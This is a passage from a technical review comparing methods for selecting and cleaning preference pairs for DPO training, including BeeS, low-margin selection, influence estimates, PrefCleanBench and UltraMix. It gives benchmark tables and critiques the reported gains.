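In a larger test, Deng and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 models on 6,000 selected pairs, about 10% of the data, and scored them on AlpacaEval 2. They used two versions of UltraFeedback, one with the original responses and one from the SimPO paper with responses generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The second version is on-policy only for the Instruct model. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw one.

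| Training pairs | Base, original responses | Base, Llama responses | Instruct, original responses | Instruct, Llama responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.61 / 6.69 | 9.61 / 6.69 | 22.92 / 22.57 | 22.92 / 22.57 |
| Random 10% | 12.33 / 10.96 | 11.58 / 9.51 | 22.74 / 24.59 | 31.51 / 31.92 |
| Widest external margins | 16.61 / 14.81 | 21.11 / 18.63 | 26.28 / 25.24 | 35.10 / 34.80 |
| Widest implicit margins | 19.33 / 17.80 | 18.88 / 16.25 | 29.71 / 29.44 | 33.71 / 32.92 |
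| BeeS | 19.53 / 19.09 | 21.67 / 20.01 | 30.03 / 30.46 | 36.36 / 36.47 |
| Full dataset | 17.32 / 15.30 | 19.92 / 16.45 | 28.64 / 26.54 | 32.31 / 32.44 |

For the Base model on the original responses, BeeS has a raw win rate of 19.09%, compared with 15.30% for the full dataset and 10.96% for a random subset of the same size. The choice of pairs therefore matters a great deal in this setting. For the Instruct model on its own responses, a random tenth of the pairs reaches 31.92% and the full dataset reaches 32.44%. Most of these on-policy pairs seem to be redundant, so a developer could cut training by 90% by picking pairs at random. Using BeeS instead adds about four points to the win rate.

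Deng and colleagues describe the gain over the full dataset as around 4% in all four settings, which is true of the raw win rates. The length-controlled gains are 2.2, 1.8, 1.4 and 4.1 points, so longer responses may account for part of the improvement in the first three. BeeS also barely beats the better single scorer. On the original responses, the implicit margin alone comes within 0.4 points of BeeS on the length-controlled measure, and on the Llama responses, the external margin does nearly as well.

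They did not repeat any runs, saying that such experiments are costly and "relatively robust". Differences of a point or less therefore mean little.

Better tuning of DPO's settings might close the gap between full-data training and BeeS on this dataset. Meng, Xia and Chen tuned those settings and gained 14.3 length-controlled points with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the full set of Llama responses. Deng and colleagues gained 13.4 with BeeS and only 9.4 with their own full-data run. The comparison is rough because the two papers may have generated and scored text differently.

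### Repeated rounds, other models and other losses

In iterative DPO, the model generates new responses in every round and trains on them before the next. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. A reward model picked the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, and BeeS kept 5,000 of the resulting pairs. The results after the third round were:

| Model and method | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length |
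|---|---|---|---|
| Base, all pairs | 29.03 | 30.86 | 2,736 |
| Base, BeeS | 32.31 | 33.91 | 2,565 |
| Instruct, all pairs | 44.51 | 53.12 | 2,860 |
| Instruct, BeeS | 48.49 | 54.99 | 2,774 |

(The paper's introduction swaps the last row's two win rates, giving 54.99 as the length-controlled figure.)

This is the best evidence for BeeS, because its responses were slightly shorter and its length-controlled gains, 3.3 and 4.0 points, were larger than the raw ones. For the Base model, BeeS was behind ordinary training after the first round but ahead after the second. Cutting the pairs from 20,000 to 5,000 reduces total computation by less than three-quarters, because the model must still generate and score responses to every prompt, which took about three and a half hours per round.

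BeeS also beat full-data training on three other chat models. The length-controlled win rate rose from 18.00 to 26.04 for Mistral-7B and from 39.67 to 46.20 for Qwen-2.5-7B, but only from 49.99 to 50.20 for Qwen-2.5-14B. The 14B model's raw win rate rose more, by about three points. Its small length-controlled gain fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate more of the data, although one model is weak evidence.

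Three other losses, IPO, KTO and SLiC, also did better on the BeeS subset than on the full data when training Llama-3-8B Base, and IPO gained more than 12 points. IPO's fixed target gap is perhaps more suitable when all the pairs have a clear winner. With the Instruct model, the subset was better in most comparisons but not all.

### What wide-margin pairs may teach

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), an older study of reward models, found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences significantly hurt a reward model's performance on test data. But when the researchers trained only on the strongest preferences, the training loss quickly fell to zero and the model learned surface patterns. The easiest pairs in Gao and colleagues' ranking, whose rejected responses are baby talk, could teach a language model just as little.

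Huang and colleagues avoid such pairs by subtracting the size of the implicit margin from the size of the external one and keeping the pairs with the highest result. This favours pairs with a large margin under the reward model and a small one under the policy. A pair with wide margins under both gets a low score, though BeeS would keep it. In experiments mainly using SimPO, training on the top 40% of pairs by this measure beat training on a random 40% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, by 2.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6.2 points for Gemma-2-9B. The two methods disagree partly because Huang and colleagues calculate implicit margins from the starting model's average log-probability per token, whereas BeeS takes them from a small model after DPO training.

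## Keeping the pairs with a small margin, and why the findings conflict

Huang and colleagues favour pairs with a small implicit margin only when the reward-model margin is wide. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin rank pairs by implicit margin alone. Training on the lowest tenth gave them better models than training on a random tenth. But when Deng and colleagues trained on low-margin pairs from one of the same datasets, they got worse models than from random pairs.

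### The argument from gradients

Because DPO's weight, $\sigma(-m)$, shrinks as the margin widens, Qi, Xu and Jin conclude that pairs near zero give the strongest training signal. They add an argument from information theory. If $p = \sigma(m)$ is the model's implied preference for the chosen response, its uncertainty about the pair is the entropy:

$$H(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest at $p = 0.5$, where the margin is zero, so the label on such a pair should be the most informative.

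But the weight keeps rising as the margin turns negative, from 0.5 at zero to 0.98 at −4. Qi, Xu and Jin acknowledge this but set it aside because, they argue, well-aligned preference data has no negative margins. Their method doesn't exclude negative margins, though. It ranks pairs by signed margin, so a pair at −4 comes ahead of a pair at 0. Under the entropy argument, the pair at −4 would rank near the bottom, because entropy is 0.13 bits at both −4 and +4, compared with 1 bit at zero.

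The paper doesn't report how many of the selected pairs have negative margins. If the scoring model disagrees with more than 10% of a dataset's labels, every pair in the lowest tenth has a negative margin. That seems likely for UltraFeedback, because its labels are noisy. The lengths of the selected responses also suggest that many margins are negative rather than close to zero. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so long responses tend to produce the largest margins in either direction, and a selection of near-zero pairs should if anything favour short ones. In the Skywork dataset, the selected responses are longer than average. The chosen ones average 2,198 tokens against 2,057 in the whole dataset, and the rejected ones 2,506 against 2,337.

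This argument also uses the gradient of the model that supplies the margins, which is usually not the model that trains on the selected pairs. The model being trained starts DPO with every margin at zero and every weight at 0.5. A low margin under the scoring model predicts a large gradient later in training only if the same pairs are hard for both models. The size of the gradient also depends on how differently a change in the parameters affects the log-probabilities of the two responses. If the responses are almost identical, that difference is small, and so is the gradient, whatever the weight.

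### How the selection works and what it gained

The method has three stages:

1. Take a model that has already gone through preference training, together with the SFT model it started from, and compute the implicit margin of every pair.
2. Sort the pairs by signed margin, lowest first.
3. Keep the pairs below a threshold, normally the lowest 10%, and train the target model on them.

The default scoring model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after iterative DPO. Qi, Xu and Jin used the selected pairs to train a reward model from Gemma-2-2B and to train the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B with DPO. Computing the margins requires four forward passes per pair, but on Skywork the whole process took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for DPO on all the data.

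The experiments used four datasets: SHP, with 385,000 human preferences, and three synthetic sets, Skywork (77,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (61,000) and RLHFlow (100,000). RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Dataset | RewardBench, random 10% | RewardBench, lowest 10% | RewardBench, all pairs | AlpacaEval 2, random 10% | AlpacaEval 2, lowest 10% | AlpacaEval 2, all pairs |
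|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 68.82 | 70.56 | 70.08 | 16.58 | 17.92 | 17.84 |
| Skywork | 71.89 | 75.88 | 78.12 | 19.60 | 20.56 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback | 70.18 | 73.27 | 73.91 | 17.53 | 18.41 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow | 73.92 | 75.24 | 75.62 | 18.57 | 19.85 | 18.74 |

Training on the tenth of pairs with the smallest margin beats training on a random tenth in every comparison. On AlpacaEval 2 the gain is only 0.9 to 1.3 points. A single score near 18% on 805 prompts has a sampling error of up to about 1.4 points, which is larger than the gain. Four gains in the same direction are still better evidence than any one of them. The scores are comparable only within the table, since the Tülu model starts at 2.57 here, while Xiao and colleagues measured 18.1 for it.

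Qi, Xu and Jin claim that their 10% subset beats the full dataset in "over 67.5%" of cases. Their printed tables don't reproduce that figure. The subset wins 7 of 8 AlpacaEval 2 scores, counting raw and length-controlled win rates, but only 11 of 20 RewardBench scores, which makes 18 of 28, or 64%. Even some of these wins say little about the selection, since a random tenth also beats the full data on half of the AlpacaEval 2 scores. (The RewardBench totals aren't plain averages of the four categories, although the paper calls them averages. With plain averages, the subset would beat the full data on three datasets instead of one.)

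The subset scores lower than the full data on reasoning in all four datasets. On Skywork, it scores 61.4%, compared with 83.5% for the full data. A random tenth of the data scores 63.4% there, so the gap comes mainly from having less data.

The baselines also included ZIP, which selects text that compresses poorly, and DiverseEvol, which selects examples unlike one another. Both were designed for ordinary fine-tuning data. The small-margin subset beat them on every AlpacaEval 2 score and on nearly every RewardBench total. It also beat Selective DPO, but the test of that method was weak because Qi, Xu and Jin ran it with 10% of the data instead of the recommended 50%. They also describe it as using policy margins and reward-model uncertainty, whereas Gao and colleagues rank pairs by validation loss.

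Length accounts for part of the benefit of selecting low-margin pairs. Selecting the longest tenth of Skywork's pairs gave 73.02% on RewardBench, achieving more than a quarter of the improvement that low-margin selection made over a random subset. Dividing each implicit reward by the response's length before ranking lowered the low-margin subset's score from 75.88% to 74.16%.

The most revealing test varied the share of SHP that the method kept:

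| Lowest-margin share kept | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| 5% | 62.83 |
| 10% | 70.56 |
| 15% | 71.06 |
| 20% | 70.81 |
| 30% | 69.78 |
| 50% | 69.92 |
| 100% | 70.08 |

The lowest 5% does far worse than any other share, which suggests that the lowest margins don't mark the best pairs. A shortage of pairs probably isn't the reason, because 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, and only 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback gave 73.27%. The useful pairs are probably just above the bottom of the ranking, with many bad ones below them. Training only on the pairs ranked between 5% and 10% would test this.

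### When the scorer is wrong and when the label is

A negative margin records a disagreement between the scoring model and the label. Its value for training depends on which of them is wrong.

Suppose a scoring model ranks 80% of pairs correctly and its errors are unrelated to the annotators'. In a dataset with 2% wrong labels, it disagrees with 21% of the labels, and only about 8% of those disagreements involve a wrong label. In the rest, the label is right and the scoring model is wrong, and a target model that makes the same mistakes could learn a lot from these pairs. With 30% wrong labels, the same scoring model disagrees with 38% of the labels, and 63% of those disagreements are labelling errors, so a rule that collected mostly useful corrections from the first dataset would collect mostly errors from this one.

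Huang and colleagues encountered this problem when designing their own measure. Their first version subtracted the signed implicit margin from the external one, so the highest-scoring pairs were those where the reward model rated the chosen response far above the rejected one and the policy's implicit reward rated it far below. Their final version uses the absolute sizes of both margins. When they compared the top 10% of pairs under each version, GPT-4 agreed with the labels noticeably more often for the final version. GPT-4 can be wrong too, but this is direct evidence that pairs with strongly negative implicit margins are more likely to be mislabelled.

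They also prove that, in a simplified setting, a learner that always trains on the pair whose current margin is furthest from its correct margin reaches a given accuracy in less than half the steps that random sampling needs. This supports hard pairs less than it seems to, because the proof assumes correct preference probabilities and distance from the correct margin isn't the same as a small margin. For example, two equally good responses have a correct margin of zero. A model that already gives them that margin has nothing to learn from the pair, but selection by small margin would still rank it highly.

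### Comparing the studies

The studies disagree about "small-margin pairs" partly because they mean different pairs by it.

| Study | Source of the margin | Negative margins | Data | Pairs kept | Model trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi, Xu and Jin | 8B model after iterative DPO | Ranked first | SHP and three synthetic sets | 10% | Tülu 3 8B SFT, Gemma-2-2B reward model | Low margins beat random |
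| Deng and colleagues | 3B model after DPO on 2,000 pairs | Tested separately | TL;DR, HH, UltraFeedback | 2,000 pairs | Llama-3.2-3B | Near-zero and negative both lose to random |
| Gao and colleagues | Models of the target's own size | Treated as hardest | UltraFeedback, Argilla | 50% | Four models of 7B to 9B | High-loss pairs do harm |
| Pang and colleagues | GPT-4's ratings | None possible | UltraFeedback | 5,000 pairs | Llama-3-8B | Results fall as the gap narrows |
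| Huang and colleagues | Reward model and starting policy | Sign ignored | The model's own responses | 40% | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B | Small implicit, wide external margin beats random |

Clean data can't be the whole explanation, because Qi, Xu and Jin also got a small gain on UltraFeedback, where other studies found harm. The share of pairs kept also matters on UltraFeedback. Deng's 2,000 most negative pairs are about the lowest 3% of that dataset, and the SHP results suggest that the very bottom of a ranking is much worse than the band above it. This might explain why training on those pairs left the model worse than no preference training, but it doesn't explain the poor results from pairs with near-zero margins.

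The choice of scoring model may explain more. Deng and colleagues train theirs on a sample of the same dataset, so a negative margin means that a label conflicts with the pattern of the other labels. Qi, Xu and Jin use a scoring model trained on other data. Its disagreements with the labels could just as well reflect its own bias, such as one towards long answers. In Skywork, the rejected responses are longer than the chosen ones on average, so a model with that bias could easily give correctly labelled pairs negative margins.

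Another result from Deng and colleagues shows how much the trained model matters. They scored each response by how much the prompt helps a model to predict it, then kept the tenth of pairs whose two scores were closest. This different kind of small gap is intended to find pairs of very similar responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Llama-3-8B model and data | Random 10% | Smallest gap, 10% | All pairs |
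|---|---|---|---|
| Base, original UltraFeedback responses | 12.33 | 13.93 | 17.32 |
| Base, Llama responses | 11.58 | 11.12 | 19.92 |
| Instruct, original UltraFeedback responses | 22.74 | 28.19 | 28.64 |
| Instruct, Llama responses | 31.51 | 34.95 | 32.31 |

Similar pairs improved the finished chat model by 3.4 to 5.5 points over random selection but did little for the Base model. Both models have the same number of parameters, so the difference must come from training, as it apparently did when Xiao and colleagues compared two models built on one network. This explanation doesn't account for the Tülu result, though, because easier prompts worked better for that model than hard ones in Xiao's experiment.

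The loss function may also be part of the problem. Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three bands by the gap between GPT-4's ratings and ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The results got worse as the gap narrowed. They suggest that when two responses are nearly the same, lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the chosen one. So after running DPO on the other pairs, they used SFT for the roughly 7,400 pairs with a rating gap below 0.5, and this improved the model. SFT on the chosen response doesn't depend much on the ranking, because imitating either response is useful if both are good.

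### Measuring what each pair does to the model

All of these studies select a group of pairs by some proxy and then look at the final win rate. Zhang and colleagues try to measure the effect of each pair directly. The exact way would be to retrain the model without that pair and compare the results, which is hopeless for tens of thousands of pairs. They estimate the effect from gradients instead. In the notation of the DPO gradient, the influence of a pair on a validation set is:

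$$I = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big\langle G_{\text{val}},\; g_c - g_r \big\rangle$$

Here $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $G_{\text{val}}$ is the direction in which training on the validation pairs would move the model. The angle brackets denote a dot product, which is positive when the two directions are similar and negative when they are opposed. The estimate leaves out the curvature of the loss, which would take too much computation.

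In this formula, $\sigma(-m)$ affects only how far a pair moves the model. The gradient argument leaves out the dot product, which determines whether the movement helps. Swapping the labels of a pair reverses the sign of $g_c - g_r$, so a wrong label on a high-weight pair turns a large benefit into a large harm.

Zhang and colleagues computed influences for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. After the first epoch of DPO, influence rose with the implicit margin, with a correlation of 0.67 for Llama. DPO gives low-margin pairs more weight, so for their influence to be lower, they must have pushed the model in less useful or even harmful directions. This is evidence against selecting low-margin pairs, at least for small models and UltraFeedback's labels. But the correlation for Llama fell to 0.06 by the fifth epoch, so the margin indicates a pair's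 value only early in training.

Computing exact influence for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on the 1B model. To find pairs with medium influence, which worked best, Zhang and colleagues instead use two scores that take five minutes to compute. They hold out 20% of the preference data for validation, train the model for one epoch on the rest, and train an auxiliary model on the validation pairs. For each training pair, they compute the implicit margin and the loss difference, which is the pair's DPO loss under the first model minus its loss under the auxiliary one. A positive difference means learning from the validation pairs also helps with this pair. They then discard pairs that are extreme on either score and retrain. Keeping the middle 80% on each score leaves 64% of the pairs.

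The next table shows how often each trained model beats its own SFT version on AlpacaEval prompts. For Pythia-410M, the margin filter keeps 70% of the pairs and the combination keeps 56%.

| Model | All pairs | Middle implicit margins | Middle loss differences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.41 | 77.25 | 84.36 | 87.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.85 | 63.88 | 68.10 | 71.52 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 67.05 | 72.38 | 72.44 | 76.03 |
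| Pythia-1.4B | 66.17 | 74.41 | 75.75 | 76.43 |
| Pythia-410M | 73.51 | 82.96 | 82.21 | 85.16 |

Removing pairs with extreme margins helped the small Pythia models a great deal but didn't help the two 8B models. For the larger models, the margin was useful only when combined with the loss difference, which is calculated using other labelled pairs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the researchers trained only small added matrices (LoRA) for the 8B models but all the weights of the Pythia models, and used different judges for the two groups. They call the win rates length-controlled, but they only capped the responses at 512 tokens and told the judge to ignore length.

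The gains also depend on accurate validation labels. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of those labels, Llama's win rate fell from 87.08 to 80.37, close to the 78.41 it reached when trained on all the data.

As further evidence that a pair's value depends on the model, they report that their method picks more of the same pairs for two Pythia models than for models from different families. Qi, Xu and Jin draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a test with three scoring models, whose selections from Skywork gave RewardBench scores between 74.85% and 75.88%. But similar scores don't show that the selections contained the same pairs. The test also kept the trained model fixed, so it provides little evidence about whether different models need different data.

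### An experiment to separate the causes

No margin can separate wrong labels, ties and pairs that are too hard for the model. Even Cho and colleagues' separate state for ties does not solve this, because it includes any pair for which there is too little evidence from the policy, and such a pair could be a tie or a hard pair with a correct label.

Sorting the pairs into these groups therefore requires evidence from outside the models. Researchers could take several thousand low-margin pairs and have 20 qualified people judge each one without seeing the original label. A large majority against the label would mean it is wrong, an even split would mean the pair is a tie, and a large majority for the label would mean it is correct but the pair is hard for the model.

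They would then add equal numbers of pairs from each group to the same core of easy pairs, matching the groups for topic and response length, and train models of perhaps 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. A control run would add the same number of extra easy pairs. In each condition, models of every size must train on the same pairs, which Gao and colleagues didn't ensure in their capacity test. Comparing each model directly with its control on 2,500 prompts would detect a difference of about two points, and several training runs per condition would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

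If wrong labels cause the damage, the first group should hurt models of every size, and reversing its labels should make it help instead. Ties should do about the same harm whichever response is labelled "chosen", and SFT on them should be harmless. If model capacity is the limit, the correct but hard pairs should hurt the 3B model and help the 14B one.

All three effects could easily be real. If they are, it would be useful to measure how much harm each group does and multiply that by its share of the low-margin pairs in a given dataset. Developers would have good reason to keep low-margin pairs for a large model if most are correct but hard, but would do better to correct or delete them if most are mislabelled.

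## Removing wrong labels, weak prompts and poor responses

Many researchers assume that every preference dataset contains some bad pairs, and that training on them harms any model, large or small. The label may be wrong, both responses may be poor, or the prompt may be too vague for any response to be good, as when it asks for product descriptions without naming any products.

If a pair is bad whichever model is trained on it, developers can clean the dataset once and use it for every model, whereas under Gao and colleagues' theory they must filter the data again for each one.

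### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) built PrefCleanBench, a benchmark that compares 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The datasets are Anthropic's HH (161,000 training pairs), UltraFeedback (55,000), PKU-SafeRLHF (73,000 pairs, with prompts about harmful subjects) and HelpSteer2 (9,000 pairs with human labels).

In LLM judging, GPT-4o scores both responses from 1 to 10, and the method treats the label as wrong if the rejected response scores higher. Checking all of HH this way costs about $350.

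The reward-gap method trains eight DPO models on the dataset from different random seeds, averages their implicit margins for each pair, and treats the labels on the lowest 10–40% of pairs as wrong. This is much like the ranking in Selective DPO, except that the models score their own training data, so a model that has memorised a wrong label can give that pair a wide margin.

Committee voting uses six public reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model counts as a vote against a pair's label if it scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. The majority version acts on a pair when there are at least four votes against its label, and the unanimous version only when there are six.

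Prompt tagging selects data using only the prompts. A model called InsTagger tags each prompt by topic and intent, and the method keeps 6,000 prompts, either those with the most tags or those that add new ones. That is less than 4% of HH but 69% of HelpSteer2. The remaining methods measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response, on the theory that a pair is useful only if the response depends on the prompt.

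Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B on each cleaned dataset, first with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO. Cleaning therefore changes both stages, and some of the benefit may come from better SFT data. They scored each model by its average reward, from a reward model not used in the cleaning, and by its win-tie rate. The win-tie rate is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o rates the model's response at least as good as one from a model trained on the uncleaned data.

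Because the win-tie rate counts ties as wins, two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts would each score 65%, not 50%. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods have a win-tie rate of at least 58%, yet ten of them lower the average reward. With 200 prompts, a rate of 65% also has a margin of error of nearly seven points. The average reward is more informative, though it still relies on scores from a single model.

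### Removing a pair or flipping its label

Five of the rules for finding bad pairs come in two versions, one that removes the pair and one that swaps its labels. Removing pairs gives a higher average reward than swapping labels in 16 of the 20 comparisons (five rules on each of the four datasets). The table shows most of the results, and its rewards are comparable only within a column.

| Method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
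|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
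| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Prompts with most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Flipping a label helps only if the label is wrong and the other response is worth learning from. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked as unreliable, and found that many had weak prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Flipping the labels leaves those prompts in the data. It also makes some correct labels wrong, as probably happened when Gao and colleagues flipped their hardest pairs. On HH, however, flipping the labels that the majority rejects works almost as well as removing the pairs, so many of those labels are probably wrong.

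Removing the pairs that the majority rejects gives the highest average reward on all four datasets. Yeh and Li credit the use of several judges. When two responses are equally bad, they argue, a single judge has to guess and keeps the pair half the time, whereas a committee splits and is more likely to remove it. But under their own rule, if six reward models each voted at random, four or more would vote against the label only 34% of the time, so the committee would keep more of these pairs than the single judge. A simpler explanation is that specialised reward models rank responses better than GPT-4o does. The committee may also share some of the scorer's preferences. With two other reward models as scorers, majority-vote removal came first in six of eight comparisons, though one of those scorers rated the model trained on uncleaned UltraFeedback highest.

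The unanimous vote removes only the pairs that all six models reject, and the majority vote removes those pairs and others. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average reward is 6.32 with nothing removed, 3.27 after the unanimous vote and 8.48 after the majority vote. HelpSteer2 has the same dip on a smaller scale. It is hard to see why removing the most clearly wrong labels would lower the reward so much when removing more labels raises it. Variation between training runs may be large, but the paper gives one figure per setting and no measure of that variation.

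How much to remove also depends on the dataset. On HH, the reward-gap method worked best when it removed 30% of the pairs. On UltraFeedback, the average reward fell steadily from 3.99 with 10% removed to 3.73 with 40% removed, and was always lower than without cleaning. Selective DPO improved results by ranking the same dataset in a similar way, though it used held-out scoring and measured success differently.

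### Eight losses, with and without cleaning

In PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li also trained Llama-3-8B with eight losses on each dataset, both before and after removing the pairs that the majority vote rejects. Earlier sections covered all of these losses except AOT, which compares the chosen and rejected responses as two whole distributions instead of pair by pair. Each cell gives the average reward without cleaning, then with it.

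| Loss | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.00 → 7.29 | 4.11 → 4.25 | 6.32 → 8.48 | 6.51 → 6.83 |
| CPO | 5.31 → 6.20 | 3.48 → 3.82 | 3.57 → 4.45 | 6.92 → 4.31 |
| SLiC | 5.48 → 6.77 | 3.70 → 3.90 | 5.70 → 6.88 | 6.06 → 6.29 |
| KTO | 4.69 → 5.05 | 3.75 → 3.78 | 3.83 → 3.37 | 6.19 → 6.26 |
| AOT | 4.88 → 6.19 | 3.72 → 3.87 | 6.09 → 7.60 | 5.85 → 6.24 |
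| IPO | 5.57 → 6.50 | 3.42 → 3.72 | 4.81 → 7.21 | 6.58 → 6.76 |
| rDPO | 4.24 → 5.39 | 3.66 → 3.79 | 4.90 → 6.04 | 5.81 → 6.16 |
| ORPO | 4.84 → 5.15 | 4.04 → 6.51 | 5.18 → 5.47 | 6.86 → 7.09 |

Cleaning raises the average reward in 30 of the 32 cases. On HH, it adds between 0.3 and 1.3. The uncleaned rewards there differ by more than that across losses, from 4.24 for rDPO to 6.00 for DPO. But DPO has the highest uncleaned reward on three of the four datasets, including HH, so a developer already using it would have gained nothing on those three by changing the loss. On the fourth, HelpSteer2, switching to CPO would have added 0.4.

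The comparison is somewhat unfair to the variants, because the paper lists only one set of settings for preference training. However, the SimPO paper tuned each method separately, and few of the variants came out ahead there either.

The rDPO row is evidence on whether a noise-tolerant loss can replace cleaning. If rDPO handled wrong labels well, cleaning should help it less than it helps DPO. On HH, cleaning helps it only slightly less, raising its score by 1.15 compared with 1.29 for DPO. rDPO trained on the cleaned data still scores below DPO trained on the uncleaned data. The bad pairs may not be the random label errors that rDPO assumes, or its error-rate setting may have been wrong for this dataset.

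A few results look unreliable. ORPO gains 2.47 on UltraFeedback, where no other loss gains more than 0.35, and its win-tie rate is 93.5%. CPO on HelpSteer2 loses 2.6 points of average reward, yet GPT-4o gives the cleaned model a win-tie rate of 70.5%. KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF also loses reward while its win-tie rate is 63.5%. Counting ties explains part of these disagreements, but any reasonable judge should detect a fall as large as CPO's.

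Yeh and Li ran the same crossed test with the 6,000 prompts that had the most tags. The average reward rose in 25 of 32 cases, including for seven of the eight loss functions on HH, where this filter discards more than 96% of the data. The benchmark has no random subset of the same size as a control. Deng and colleagues found that a random tenth of a dataset could sometimes do nearly as well as all of it, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from selecting prompts by their tags.

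Finally, they repeated the majority-vote test with DPO on four more base models, from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen-2.5-7B. On HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, cleaning helped all four. The gain on HH was 1.42 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.29 for the 8-billion one. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, counting Llama-3-8B as well, the average reward rose in five cases and fell in five, never by much more than 0.3. The benefit therefore depends mainly on the dataset, as one would expect if bad pairs cause the harm. This is only weak evidence against the capacity theory, because the committee's vote is meant to detect wrong labels, not correctly labelled pairs that are too hard for a small model.

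### Combining five datasets: UltraMix

*When Data is the Algorithm* pools five datasets and keeps the better pairs from each. The largest is TuluDPO, with 273,000 pairs. The others are UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, the 44,000-pair ORPO dataset, and a set of 55,000 pairs that each contain a working program and a deliberately broken one. Llama-3.3-70B rated every prompt's quality and difficulty and classified its task type, and a reward model scored the responses. In the four datasets that aren't only about code, 20–30% of the labels conflicted with the reward model's scores.

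The recipe for the new mixture, UltraMix, has four steps:

1. Keep a pair only if its prompt is good or excellent and harder than "very easy", and the reward model agrees with its label.
2. In each dataset, drop the quarter of the remaining pairs whose chosen responses score lowest. For the code dataset, keep only the top fifth.
3. Remove duplicate prompts, which leaves about 170,000 pairs.
4. Put back about 17,000 pairs on maths and code and 3,000 that exercise instruction-following, some of them with only average prompts.

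UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and 81% of them come from TuluDPO. The next table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction-following. A program can check the answers, so no judge is involved.

| DPO training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 58.39 |
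| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| Mixture after step 3 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| UltraMix without the label check | 52.86 | 58.79 |
| UltraMix | 56.04 | 62.05 |

UltraMix also beat TuluDPO on six other models, by 1.1 to 1.9 points. Without the label check, the recipe does worse than TuluDPO. But a mixture built with that filter alone did not beat TuluDPO, and neither did one built only on prompt quality.

The first three steps, which are cleaning in the strict sense, gained just 0.2 points over TuluDPO for Llama and 0.9 for Qwen. Most of the improvement came from step 4, which restored tasks that the filters had thinned out. The researchers added that step after seeing weak scores in coding, maths and instruction-following, then measured the improvement on the same benchmarks, so some of it may come from overfitting to them.

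The paper attributes the final rise, from 55.36 to 56.04 for Llama, to the 3,000 instruction-following pairs. But its breakdown by source suggests a bigger change between those two versions, with pairs from UltraFeedback falling from about 17,000 to 8,000 and pairs from TuluDPO rising by about 12,000.

### Chosen responses that are worse than the model's own

A correct label means only that the chosen response is the better of the two. As a model improves, it may start to write better responses than the chosen ones in the data. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) proposed an early filter for this problem in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*. They first train a reward model on the preference data. Before each pass over the data, the policy writes a new response to every prompt, and the method drops any pair whose chosen response scores lower than the new one, so the standard rises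 as the policy improves. DPO never trains on the new responses.

One argument is that a poor response labelled as chosen is more harmful than a good response labelled as rejected. A model can write a good answer in many ways, so making one of them less likely does little harm, but making a poor answer more likely takes probability from all the good ones. This depends on DPO making the chosen response more likely, which it often doesn't.

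The experiments still support the filter, at least for small models. Morimura and colleagues made a high-quality dataset in which the chosen response was the best of 16, and mixed it half and half with data in which the chosen response was the better of only two. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with the filter on the mixed data did as well as one trained with ordinary DPO on the high-quality data alone. With a 160-million-parameter model, DPO did worse on the mixed data than on the high-quality data, while PPO did about equally well on both.

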